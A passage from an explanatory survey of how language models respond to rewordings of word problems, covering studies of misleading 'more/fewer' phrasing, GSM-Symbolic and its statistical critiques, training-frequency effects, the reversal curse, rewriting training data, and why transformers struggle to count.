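| A program | not tested | 78% |

The difference between 60% and 67% could easily be due to chance. But among people who had taken a programming course, asking for a function produced far more correct answers than asking for an equation. Ehrlich and colleagues think that programming teaches people to see a formula as a procedure that turns one number into another, and that the new wording helps only people who have learned this.

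In a separate test, people filled in the missing numbers in equations. Non-programmers got 68% right when the equation was a ratio (C/S = ?/?), but only 36% when the same relationship was written as a pair of multiples (?C = ?S).

### When "more" calls for subtraction

Lewis and Mayer studied a simpler trap in 1987. Suppose that Alice has 5 apples and the question is how many Bob has. Opedal and colleagues give two ways of completing the problem:

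- "Bob has 3 fewer apples than Alice." Bob has 5 − 3 = 2 apples.
- "Alice has 3 more apples than Bob." Bob's apples plus 3 make 5, so he has 5 − 3 = 2 apples.

These sentences are equivalent. "Fewer" correctly suggests subtraction, but "more" suggests addition, and someone who takes it as an instruction to add, much as STUDENT took "times" as an instruction to multiply, will answer 8. Researchers call the wording with "fewer" consistent and the wording with "more" inconsistent. "Matching" and "conflicting" are clearer names here because "consistency" already has another meaning.

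Conflicting wordings are harder for children and, to a lesser extent, for adults. Lewis and Mayer's explanation is that people prefer the matching form, so they have to turn "Alice has 3 more than Bob" into "Bob has 3 fewer than Alice" before they can use it, and they sometimes make a mistake. Hegarty and colleagues found in 1995 that unsuccessful solvers often go straight from the words and numbers to a calculation, while successful solvers are more likely to picture the situation. So a wrong answer of 8 may come from rewording the sentence incorrectly or from never trying to reword it.

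### Giving the same traps to language models

Opedal and colleagues tested whether language models have three of the weaknesses known in children. For each test, they used a program to generate 500 pairs of new problems, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training. In one problem, Avery has 15 desks and buys 18 more, and Natalie has 16 fewer desks than Avery, so Natalie has 15 + 18 − 16 = 17 desks. In the conflicting version of such a problem, Avery has 16 more desks than Natalie. The answer is still 17, but a solver who takes "more" as a cue to add 16 gets 49.

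The table shows the accuracy of some of the models when the prompt told them to work step by step.

| Model | Matching wording | Conflicting wording | Giving and receiving | Comparing | No carrying | Carrying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 13B Chat | 67.0% | 28.6% | 79.4% | 48.0% | 73.8% | 78.6% |
| LLaMA 2 70B Chat | 82.8% | 61.4% | 99.0% | 76.2% | 97.0% | 95.8% |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 85.4% | 71.6% | 98.2% | 83.8% | 97.0% | 94.6% |
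| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 89.2% | 87.8% | 97.0% | 93.0% | 97.8% | 98.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.4% | 72.4% | 99.2% | 91.4% | 99.6% | 99.6% |

Only the test of matching and conflicting wording uses paraphrases. Accuracy was lower on the conflicting wording in all 23 combinations of model and prompt that the researchers tested, and the difference was statistically significant in 20. More capable models did not always have a smaller drop. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell by 18 points, while the older GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell by just over 1.

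Working step by step made the models more accurate but usually widened the gap. For LLaMA 2 13B Chat, the gap grew from about 5 points to 38. Without written steps, the model got only 16.4% of the matching problems right, so the gap could not have been larger than 16.4 points, and its small size isn't a sign of greater reliability.

The second test compared two kinds of story problem that need the same arithmetic. In one, Alice has 5 apples and gives 3 to Bob, which leaves her with 5 − 3 = 2. The other compares how many apples two people have. Children find the first kind easier, and most models also did better on it. But the comparison problems used matching and conflicting wordings at random, so some of this gap may come from problems where "more" or "fewer" suggests the wrong operation.

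The third test changed only the numbers. Children find 22 − 3 harder than 5 − 3, partly because 22 − 3 requires borrowing from the tens column. Carrying and borrowing made almost no difference to the models, with a significant effect in only one of the 23 tests. The models shared children's difficulties in understanding the problem and planning a solution, but not this one in calculating the answer.

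Opedal and colleagues think the most plausible cause is the training text. If people mostly write problems with matching wording, models get more training on those. The researchers couldn't inspect the models' training data, so they looked at three public collections of word problems (MAWPS, ASDiv-A and SVAMP) and found 15 comparisons with matching wording and 3 with conflicting wording. The imbalance fits the explanation, but 18 problems are very few compared with the amount of text the models were trained on.

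### New names, new numbers and extra clauses

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) took 100 problems from GSM8K, a public collection of school maths problems, and turned each into a template with blanks for names and numbers. It then filled in the blanks to make 50 versions of each problem and tested 25 models on them.

Some of these changes are much closer to paraphrase than others. Replacing "Maya" with "Sophie" leaves the calculation and the answer the same. New numbers make a new question with a new answer, and an extra clause can do the same. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. In a longer version, the price drops again to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, and the call costs $24. A model that solves only the shorter problem may have failed the longer one because the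 maths is harder, so its failure is weak evidence about the effect of wording.

| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | One extra clause | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 63.4% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 68.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 53.8% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
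| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

When Mirzadeh and colleagues changed only the names, the scores varied from one set of questions to another but stayed close to the original score. Changing the numbers lowered the scores more. The researchers suggested that the models were imitating steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically.

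### Was the drop on GSM-Symbolic real?

A model that gets 90% of questions right in the long run could easily score 87 or 93 on any particular 100 by chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues used a test that treats the original score as exact. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) argued for a test that allows for chance in both sets of questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept in a revised version of *GSM-Symbolic* that their results are not statistically significant under those assumptions.

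But they reject the assumptions, because treating a model like a coin that lands on "correct" 90% of the time ignores how it did on the original question. They argue that someone who understood a problem should solve it again when only the names change, and someone who couldn't solve it should fail again. They give the example of a pupil who can do all the primary-school questions on a test and none of the harder ones. If half the questions are of each kind, the pupil scores 50% every time, while a coin's score would vary between attempts. Unlike this pupil, Gemma 2 9B sometimes failed on a renamed version of a problem it had solved in the original.

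Most of the models always chose the most likely next token, so random word choice can't explain why their answers to two versions differed. This supports the claim that models are inconsistent when the names change, but it doesn't answer Ivanova and colleagues, who questioned whether accuracy had fallen.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the open models. Their analysis accounted for differences in difficulty between problems and for the template that all versions of a problem share. They found a significant change for only 8 models, even before correcting for the number of models tested. The new problems also contained larger numbers than the originals, and allowing for this removed the effect in 4 of the 8.

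Mirzadeh and colleagues ruled out arithmetic as the main cause because Gemma 2 9B's written calculations were correct 98.9% of the time on the original problems and 98.3% on the new ones. If a problem takes four calculations, that difference would lower the model's accuracy by only about 2 percentage points, but its accuracy fell by 8. Długosz and colleagues point out, however, that larger numbers may also interfere with planning, so accurate calculations don't rule out the larger numbers as a cause.

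The models had received eight solved examples before each question. When Długosz and colleagues changed how these solutions were written, such as by rewording them or turning them into code, the drop was no longer significant in any of the new formats for five of the eight models. So the apparent effect of changing a problem can depend on how the examples before it are written.

### Five small kiwis

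The irrelevant clauses caused much larger drops, which are harder to attribute to chance. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues noticed that models often turned statements into operations in this way, for example by interpreting "discount" as multiplication regardless of context.

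*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) disputes this reading. It describes a March 2026 test of GPT-4o and two newer models from Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where most of the original researchers worked, had not released the problems with irrelevant clauses, so Opus 4.6 wrote new ones. The new problems caused almost the same drop as the originals. Another model, GPT-5.5, then checked whether each clause was truly irrelevant, and passed only 117 of 945. In one rejected clause, three of a player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers", which could well change the score. On the remaining 117 problems, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, too little to distinguish from no loss.

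GPT-4o was the same version that was current in 2024, so its loss can't have almost disappeared because the model was newer. The difference must come from the questions. GPT-5.5 may have kept the clauses that are easiest to ignore, but a more lenient check by Opus kept 36% of the problems and led to the same conclusion.

Not every mistake in the original test can be blamed on ambiguity. The small kiwis in one problem still count as kiwis. In another problem, Liam buys supplies that total $291. The question says that he pays today's prices and that prices were 10% lower last year, but the model o1-preview took off the 10% and answered $261.90. A third problem is less clear. It asks how much more 10 loaves cost than 10 muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The expected answer ignores the donation, but a reader could reasonably wonder why the question includes it.

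The newest models seldom fail on ordinary school problems. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025) reports near-perfect results for o3, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on problems that need only straightforward arithmetic with the given numbers. On a selection of items from PISA, an international school test, o3 got everything right, while 15-year-olds had averaged 41%. o3 therefore lost no points to awkward wording on those items, but the result doesn't compare two wordings of the same problem. The models' advantage also did not extend to problems that need more than straightforward arithmetic.

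Some of the improvement may also come from models recognising familiar problems. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that the latest commercial models no longer make the mistakes that earlier models made on classic tests of human reasoning, and suggests that they may have become better at recognising well-known problems from their training data. The problems that Opedal and colleagues generated in 2024 were a stricter test because the models couldn't have recognised them.

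### What it means when people make the same mistakes

Many engineering students handle "six times as many" inconsistently, but this doesn't prove that they don't understand it. The student who pointed to 6S, for example, knew that there were more students than professors and had trouble only with the notation. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) makes a similar argument about language models, using the Moses illusion. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that the story is about Noah. Their mistake shows that they sometimes answer by association, not that they can't reason in other ways, and the same applies to a model that makes the same mistake.

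The comparison doesn't establish that the models understand, either. Two students can write 6S = P for different reasons, and a model could produce it for another, such as the reversed equation appearing many times in its training data. Opedal and colleagues think it possible that models and people process the text of a problem in similar ways, but less likely than an effect of the training data. The carrying test gives some support to their caution. Children have trouble with carrying partly because their working memory is limited, and the models showed no sign of that trouble, so a resemblance at one step doesn't extend to the whole process.

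*(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) tested models on twelve tasks that psychologists use to study faulty reasoning. Most of the models' wrong answers were not the ones that people tend to give. GPT-3.5 gave the largest share of typically human wrong answers, at only 21.7% of its responses.

People and models can also react in opposite ways to the same change. *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?* (2024) took problems about people working together, where the number of workers affects how much they produce, and kept most of the wording but had the people walk together instead, so that their number no longer mattered. Human solvers found the new problems easier, but accuracy fell considerably for GLM-4, one of the models tested. In 52.8% of the models' wrong answers to the new problems, the calculation still included the number of people.

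## Dependence on the wordings in the training text

Opedal and colleagues suspected that models do worse when "more" calls for subtraction because people seldom write problems that way. Other researchers have tested more generally whether models do worse on what people seldom write. Some compared how trained models handle common and rare versions of a task, and others trained models on text they wrote themselves.

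The idea follows from how a language model learns. During training, the model receives the start of a text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure adjusts the network's connections to make the actual next token more likely. If "212°F" follows "100°C" on thousands of web pages, the link between them gets thousands of adjustments, while a link that appears on one page gets very few. Adjustments for one wording can also help with another if the network represents the two in similar ways, as Lake and Baroni's network did with "run" and "walk". But the procedure doesn't guarantee this, and the same network failed to connect "jump" with either word.

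### Common and rare tasks

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues predicted that models would do better at common tasks than at rare ones that are no harder. ("Autoregression" means predicting each token from the ones before it.) They tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, mostly without asking them to work step by step. The table shows some of the results for GPT-4.

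| Common task | Accuracy | Rare task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32 | 33% | Multiply it by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
| Decode a message by moving each letter back 3 places in the alphabet | 76% | Move each letter back 2 places | 2% |
| Join the first letters of a list of words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Sort words into alphabetical order | 80% | Sort them into reverse order | 32% |

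The first formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so the web has many examples of it, while the second has no particular use. The two formulas give different answers for the same inputs, and one set of answers might have been easier to produce. But when the researchers chose inputs that gave the same answers under both, GPT-4 still scored 44% on the common formula and 0% on the rare one.

Difficulty is unlikely to explain the cipher result, since moving back two places takes less counting than moving back three. The shift of three is well known because Julius Caesar used it.

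In C4, a public collection of web text, "alphabetical order" is about 150 times as common as its reverse, but "ascending order" and "descending order" are about equally common. GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in both directions (82% and 80%).

McCoy and colleagues had to estimate these frequencies from public text because OpenAI had not released GPT-4's training data. The estimates don't fit every result. The most common shift in C4 is 13, which people use on forums to hide spoilers, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. The comparisons control for difficulty quite well, but the researchers could not change how often each task appeared in training, so the link between training frequency and performance is only a correlation.

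### Common answers and common questions

The frequency of the answer can matter too. McCoy and colleagues explain why with Bayes' rule, which in this case gives:

P(answer | question) ∝ P(question | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor on the right measures how well the question fits the answer, and the second how common the answer is in general. If only one answer fits, how common it is should make no difference. But a trained network only estimates the fit, so a wrong answer can also seem to fit.

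Suppose a model has to count a list of 29 letters, and it estimates how well each answer fits the list as 0.5 for 29 and 0.4 for 30. If "30" is three times as common in text as "29", multiplying fit by relative frequency gives 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for 29 and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for 30, so the model answers 30. The estimates and frequencies here are invented, but GPT-4 did answer 30 when given a list of 29 letters. The formula describes the problem a model faces, and the researchers don't claim a network carries out this calculation.

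One experiment separated the effect of a number's frequency from the effect of its size. It used numbers up to 100 that were much more common than others close by, and compared counting to those totals with counting to the numbers one or two above and below. The average size was the same, but both models were much more accurate on the common totals.

GPT-4 also put a reversed list of words back in order more often when the result was an ordinary sentence (97% of the time) than when it was a jumble (53%). In a cipher test, it changed "a bridge of their owl" to the more ordinary "a bridge of their own".

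Two paraphrases have the same correct answer, so how often that answer appears in the training text can't by itself explain why a model gets only one of them right. Answer frequency can still contribute if one wording makes the model less certain which answer fits, because a common wrong answer then has more influence.

The frequency of the input had less effect. GPT-4 correctly encoded 21% of ordinary sentences in the 13-place cipher and 11% of jumbled ones, but several other tasks showed no significant difference. The exception was recalling birthdays, where GPT-4 gave the right date for 99% of the public figures whose names were most common online and 23% of those whose names were least common. A birthday can't be worked out from a name, so the model must have learned each one separately.

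### One calculation with different instructions

None of these comparisons changes only the wording of a question. McCoy and colleagues came closer with three versions of the temperature task. The basic version was an instruction to multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32. Another began with the statement that the task was to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. The third began with the uninformative statement that the model must return an answer based on an input.

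All three wordings require the same calculation on the same numbers, so this is a controlled test of wording. Both models did much better when the instructions mentioned Celsius and Fahrenheit. The researchers used only temperatures above 500 that were not multiples of 10, which excluded 99.8% of the conversions they found in a sample of web text. This makes it less likely, though not impossible, that the models had memorised the answers.

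The empty sentence also improved both models' scores significantly. Familiarity with temperature conversion can't explain that, so some sensitivity to wording has another cause.

Writing numbers in unusual ways also lowered accuracy. GPT-4 multiplied three-digit numbers correctly 46% of the time when they were in digits and 39% when they were in words, a difference small enough to be chance. With alternating capitals, as in "tWo HuNdReD", its accuracy was only 17%. This format is certainly rare, but it also splits the words into different tokens, which could itself lower accuracy.

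### A model trained to reason

OpenAI trained its o1 models to work through a problem before answering, which might have made them less dependent on common text. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview. The model did far better than earlier models on rare tasks. At first, it also did about equally well on common and rare tasks. It joined the first letters of words correctly 100% of the time and the second letters 99.9% of the time.

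These scores left almost no room for a difference to appear, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview was again better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It also did better with a cipher shift of 13 than with 12, except when the decoded message was a highly probable sentence. On the letter-joining task, it scored almost perfectly on both versions but used far more tokens on the rare one.

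The effect of common answers was easier to see. The model's accuracy at decoding ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. Reasoning training had therefore reduced the dependence on frequency without removing it. The models of 2026 are much stronger than o1-preview, so revealing any remaining effect in them would probably require even harder tasks.

### Do more probable prompts score higher?

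If familiar wording helps, a developer could choose the most familiar version of an instruction. One measure of familiarity is *perplexity*, which is low when a model assigns high probability to a text. Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022) compared many prompts for each of a wide range of tasks in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, and found that prompts with lower perplexity tended to get better results.

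This correlation comes from comparing prompts that also differ in other ways. A clumsy instruction, for example, may be both improbable and unclear. *Monotonic Paraphrasing Improves Generalization of Language Model Prompting* (2024) reports a strong correlation for most of its tasks, but not for sorting news stories into world, business, sport and science. The paper suggests that precise instructions matter more in this task, which has four categories to tell apart.

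Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Adam's Law*. They had GPT-4o mini write 20 paraphrases of each school maths problem in the GSM8K test set, half with common words and half with rare ones. They kept the paraphrases with the highest and lowest word frequencies, and three annotators checked that both meant the same as the original. This left 738 of 1,319 problems.

| Model | Rare words | Common words |
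|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 60.7% | 68.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.6% | 71.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.5% | 88.8% |

The differences of about 8 points are large for problems with the same meaning, but frequency may not be the cause. GPT-4o mini was told to use "less common, more complex words", so the two versions differed in complexity as well as frequency.

The frequency measure also ignores word order. It gives "A neuron is to the left of an astrocyte" the same score as "An astrocyte is to the left of a neuron." It measures only how common the words are, and a question made of common words can still be phrased unusually.

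Two other details are reasons for caution. First, the scores are surprisingly low even with common words. DeepSeek-V3, a very large model, scored below the 74% that Mirzadeh and colleagues reported for the much smaller Llama 3 8B on a sample of the original problems, although Llama's prompt included solved examples. Second, Lu and colleagues report that the models solved the common version of every problem they had solved in the rare version, whereas rewording usually causes some gains and some losses, as Faghih and colleagues found.

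### Biographies that a model could recite but not use

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied training with text they controlled. They invented 100,000 people and gave each one a birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. A program turned these facts into six-sentence biographies. One invented person, Anya Briar Forger, "was born on October 2, 1996" in one version and "came into this world" on that date in another.

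They trained small models from scratch on these biographies, then trained them further on questions and answers about half of the people, such as which company Anya worked for. They then tested the models on the same kinds of questions about the other half. By that point, the models had been trained on every biography and on the form of the questions, but not on any questions about the people in the test.

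| Versions of each biography in training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One wording, sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, sentences in a fixed order | 41% |
| One wording, sentences shuffled in five ways | 70% |
| Five wordings, sentences shuffled | 96.6% |

The model trained on a single wording had memorised the biographies. It could continue one correctly, including the employer's name, but usually couldn't name the employer when asked. In the egg example, the same failure to recall a fact would mean that the model could continue a text about dozens but couldn't say what a dozen is. A larger model that saw each biography 1,350 times had the same problem.

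To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to read facts from the network's internal state as it processed a biography. When the network had been trained on one wording in a fixed order, the classifier identified the employer only about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to almost 100%. The network had linked the employer to everything that came before it in the text, and a question that contains only the person's name leaves out most of that text. When the network had been trained on five wordings in varied orders, the classifier identified the employer almost every time as soon as the person's name appeared.

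In the table, changing the order seems to have helped more than changing the words. But each person's biography had to appear in several different orders. Shuffling it only once, so that the model always saw the same shuffled version, reduced the score to 4.4%.

Mixing the questions and answers about half of the people into the original training also raised the score for the other half, to 86.6%, even with one wording per biography. Giving some people several versions of their biography improved the answers about others who had only one. A fact that appears on the web in a single wording may therefore be easier to recall than the lowest score suggests.

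The experiment used small models and invented facts. According to *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), which uses the same kind of biographies, earlier work has found that small models trained on them store and use facts much as large models do. The experiment shows that a lack of varied wording can make a memorised fact inaccessible, but it still does not show how many memorised facts are inaccessible in a large commercial model.

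### From A to B and from B to A

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found a related failure in larger models in *The Reversal Curse*. They gave GPT-3 extra training on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". One set of 30 facts always put the name first and another always put the description first, across 30 paraphrases of each fact. They then asked the model new questions in both directions.

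| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When asked who directed the film, the name-first model could only guess. It gave the right name no higher probability than a random name from the training set. Changing the model size, using more training sentences, and adding extra facts that appeared in both orders made no real difference.

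Berglund and colleagues also looked for the effect in facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent in 79% of cases, which gave 1,573 celebrity-parent pairs. Given the parent's name, it could identify the celebrity in only 33% of those pairs, even with ten attempts. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't identify him as her son when given her name.

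This second result is a correlation. Web pages probably mention the celebrity first much more often, but the researchers couldn't check GPT-4's training data. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about private people, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Llama models without such training showed the same pattern.

"Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" and "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" depend on the same fact, but they aren't paraphrases because they have different answers. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that the reversed statement "B is A" doesn't necessarily follow from "A is B". For example, all whales are mammals, but not all mammals are whales.

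The training sentences "Daphne Barrington is the director of the film" and "The director of the film is Daphne Barrington" are paraphrases of each other. Even so, the questions the model could answer in this experiment depended on which one it had learned from.

The same models do not have this problem when the fact is in the prompt. When "A is B" appears there, GPT-4 can infer "B is A". A system can therefore avoid the problem if it finds the relevant sentence and reads it before answering.

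### Newer work on reversal

Later experiments suggest that the failure comes from word order. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) tested this with controlled sets of facts that separated word order from the meaning of the relationship. The models could understand that one relationship was the inverse of another. When their training included both orders, they were almost equally accurate in the two directions.

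Changing how a model learns can also help. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% on one reversal task for GLM, a model whose training includes filling in missing passages, compared with 0% for Llama. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues kept next-token prediction but trained on every text twice, once forwards and once with the words in reverse order. They left names intact, so the model would still read "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" as a name. Training this way greatly improved performance on reversal tasks. They argue that more web text alone won't solve the problem, because many facts will always be rare.

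Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, dispute the view that the failure is built into models that predict the next token. When they changed the recipe for the training data, a model with 1 billion parameters got 50% of reversals right, up from almost none, so the failure isn't inevitable.

A model may score better without storing a single fact that it can use in both directions. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined models after successful training of this kind and found little evidence of a shared representation. The two directions seemed to be stored separately. The training worked only if it made the model predict the answer to the reverse question, which is close to teaching the second direction directly.

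### Rewriting the text before training

Allen-Zhu and Li recommend having a small language model rewrite important but rare material before training. The rewriting model doesn't need to have learned the facts, because the text it rewrites contains them. *Knowledge-Instruct* (2025) tested a version of this by giving a Llama model extra training on facts about companies. Accuracy rose with the number of paraphrases per fact, but the gains began to level off at about three.

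Developers can do the same with ordinary web pages. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes one method that turns a page into clear, well-organised prose and another that turns it into questions and answers. *BeyondWeb* (2025) found that a more capable rewriting model did not necessarily produce better training text, and that too little variety in style led to diminishing returns.

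In September 2026, Lee, Huang and colleagues compared paraphrases with more thorough rewriting in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*. They used 36 computer science papers, legal opinions and medical case reports that their models hadn't seen. One training version used each document and nine paraphrases. Others added or substituted a blog post, a textbook chapter and a set of questions and answers on the same material. Every version had the same amount of text about the documents. The table gives multiple-choice results for OLMo 2 7B, an open model, in the test that most closely resembled its original training.

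| Training text | Facts stated in the documents | Inferences from them |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Original documents only | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Originals and nine paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Originals, paraphrases and other genres | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Other genres only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

Paraphrasing added almost nothing here. Lee and colleagues found that it helped only with small *batches*, the groups of texts a model processes before each adjustment to its connections. They think this may explain why earlier studies disagreed about the value of paraphrasing.

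The other genres helped much more, although they contained the exact answers less often than the originals did. Unlike a paraphrase, a textbook chapter explains why something is true and connects it with other ideas. Different models wrote the paraphrases and the other genres, but the researchers report that the strength of the writing model made little difference. The smallest OLMo model, with 1 billion parameters, gained little from the extra genres, and larger models gained more.

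Rewording may have helped so much with the biographies because most of the facts in each one were unrelated. Anya's place of work depended on her employer, but the program chose her other details independently, so there was little for a textbook chapter to explain. Lee and colleagues' questions about stated facts also stayed close to the documents' wording. They measure how much the model learned, and a model could improve on them without becoming more consistent across rewordings of a question.

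## Counting and arithmetic inside language models

A model may know every word in two questions and still have to work out their answers in different ways. Suppose a user types the word "egg" twelve times and asks how many items are in the list, then asks "What is 7 plus 5?" Both answers are 12, but the model has to account for every egg to answer the first question, and missing one gives 11. It can answer the second from just two numbers. The difference grows with the total, because a list of 200 eggs is more than sixteen times as long as a list of 12, while "150 plus 50" is about as long as "7 plus 5".

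A transformer passes text through a fixed number of layers, each of which updates a vector at every token's position. First, *attention* brings in information from other positions, and then units called *neurons* process each position separately. After the last layer, the vector at the final position determines the next token. A model that has to give a total immediately therefore has the same number of layers to compute it, whether the list has 12 eggs or 200.

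### Letters hidden inside tokens

Counting letters is harder in one way than counting eggs, because the network doesn't receive the letters. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) explains that ChatGPT reads "strawberry" as three tokens, the last of which is "berry". The network receives only a number identifying each token. To count the r's, it must have learned from other text that "berry" contains two and that the earlier tokens contain one more.

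According to *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024), most models in 2024 answered that "strawberry" has two r's. The paper's workaround is to ask for a list of the letters first and then for the number of r's in the list, after which ChatGPT gave the right answer, 3. Letters written out separately are normally separate tokens, so the model can process them like any other items.

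*LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024) describes a test in which models had to count a particular letter or all the characters in 500 randomly chosen words. Every model struggled, and their accuracy was about the same as, or lower than, their scores on the much harder MMLU exam.

Tokens may be only part of the cause. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) also considers a theory that the size of certain parts of a network limits how many letters it can count. But many models that miscount are larger than the theory requires, and the paper concludes that researchers still don't fully understand the failure.

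By November 2025, the most advanced models could count the r's in "strawberry" when asked directly. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) shows that small changes to the question still caused errors in ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini. Gemini, for example, answered wrongly when the question misspelled the word with an extra r and included a remark in brackets. The paper also presents signs that developers had trained recent models on the strawberry question. Its examples are hand-picked screenshots, so they don't show how often such errors occur, and newer models have come out since. But a model that counts correctly in "strawberry" and fails on a misspelling of it has probably learned the answer to that question better than it has learned to count letters.

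### Why attention makes exact totals hard

In the list of eggs, the items are whole words, so hidden letters don't matter. The difficulty comes from attention. When attention collects information from several positions, it gives each one a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The result is an average, and you can't tell from an average how many things went into it.

*When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) shows that a transformer layer can't count the items in a list without information about their positions. If the list "egg, egg, cup" is typed twice in a row, the number of eggs rises from two to four, but eggs still make up two-thirds of the items, so the layer produces exactly the same output for both lists. Real models do have information about position, which makes the problem solvable, since the share of eggs multiplied by the length of the list gives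 their number.

One solution that Yehudai and colleagues analyse gives every kind of token its own slot in the vector. Each egg adds to one slot and each cup to another, and the network reads the egg slot. The count is exact if the vector has at least as many numbers as there are kinds of token. Language models have far more kinds of token than the vector has numbers, so the slots overlap and other words interfere with the count of eggs. In the worst cases, the error grows at least as fast as the square root of the list's length.

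The other solution directs attention only to the eggs. If there are c eggs, each gets a weight of 1/c, and the network has to turn that weight back into c. Small totals are easy to tell apart:

- With 2 eggs, each weight is 0.5, and with 3 it is 0.333, a difference of 0.167.
- With 24 eggs, each weight is 0.0417, and with 25 it is 0.0400, a difference of 0.0017.

The second difference is a hundred times smaller. Yehudai and colleagues prove that this method stays exact only if the part of the network that converts weights into totals grows in proportion to the length of the text. A network that can't distinguish such small differences will often be slightly wrong, and the bias toward common totals can then affect its answer, as it did when GPT-4 counted 29 letters as 30.

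Transformers can still count in principle. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) proves that they can express very complicated conditions on the numbers of different tokens in a text. Yehudai and colleagues agree that exact solutions exist, but claim that with a large vocabulary these solutions need such extreme connection strengths that training is very unlikely to find them.

The paper's experiments on small transformers support this. As the number of distinct tokens rose well above the length of the vectors, the models' errors approached those of a method that always guesses the average count. Extra layers delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. Models trained on lists of 50 items also failed as soon as the lists got longer.

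The researchers then tested four language models with between 2 and 4 billion parameters, requiring them to answer immediately. Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B got much worse as the lists grew. Qwen 2.5 3B and Phi 3.5 Mini, whose training included much more code, mathematics or logic, did far better, though their errors also rose with length. Yehudai and colleagues see this rise in errors as a limit of the design, but they leave open how it affects the largest models. The gap between the two pairs shows that training also matters a great deal.

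### Keeping track of the length of a line

Models learn some kinds of counting without being trained specifically to count. Many emails, court rulings and computer programs have lines of a fixed maximum width. To predict where a line will end, a model needs an estimate of how many characters the line already contains, even though its input consists only of tokens.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. Haiku is a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. In one test, the lines had a limit of 50 characters and the current line had 42. The next word was "aluminum", which needed ten characters with its space and full stop. Only eight remained, so Haiku started a new line. The researchers traced the steps:

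1. The vector for each token includes information about the token's length.
2. Several *attention heads*, which are parallel parts of the attention stage, estimate how far along the line the text has got. Each works roughly by multiplying the number of tokens since the last line break by four, the average length of a token, and then correcting for longer or shorter tokens.
3. Heads in the next layer combine and sharpen these estimates.
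4. Other heads compare the result with the width of earlier lines to find how much space is left.
5. Near the end of the network, the model compares that space with the length of the word it is about to write.

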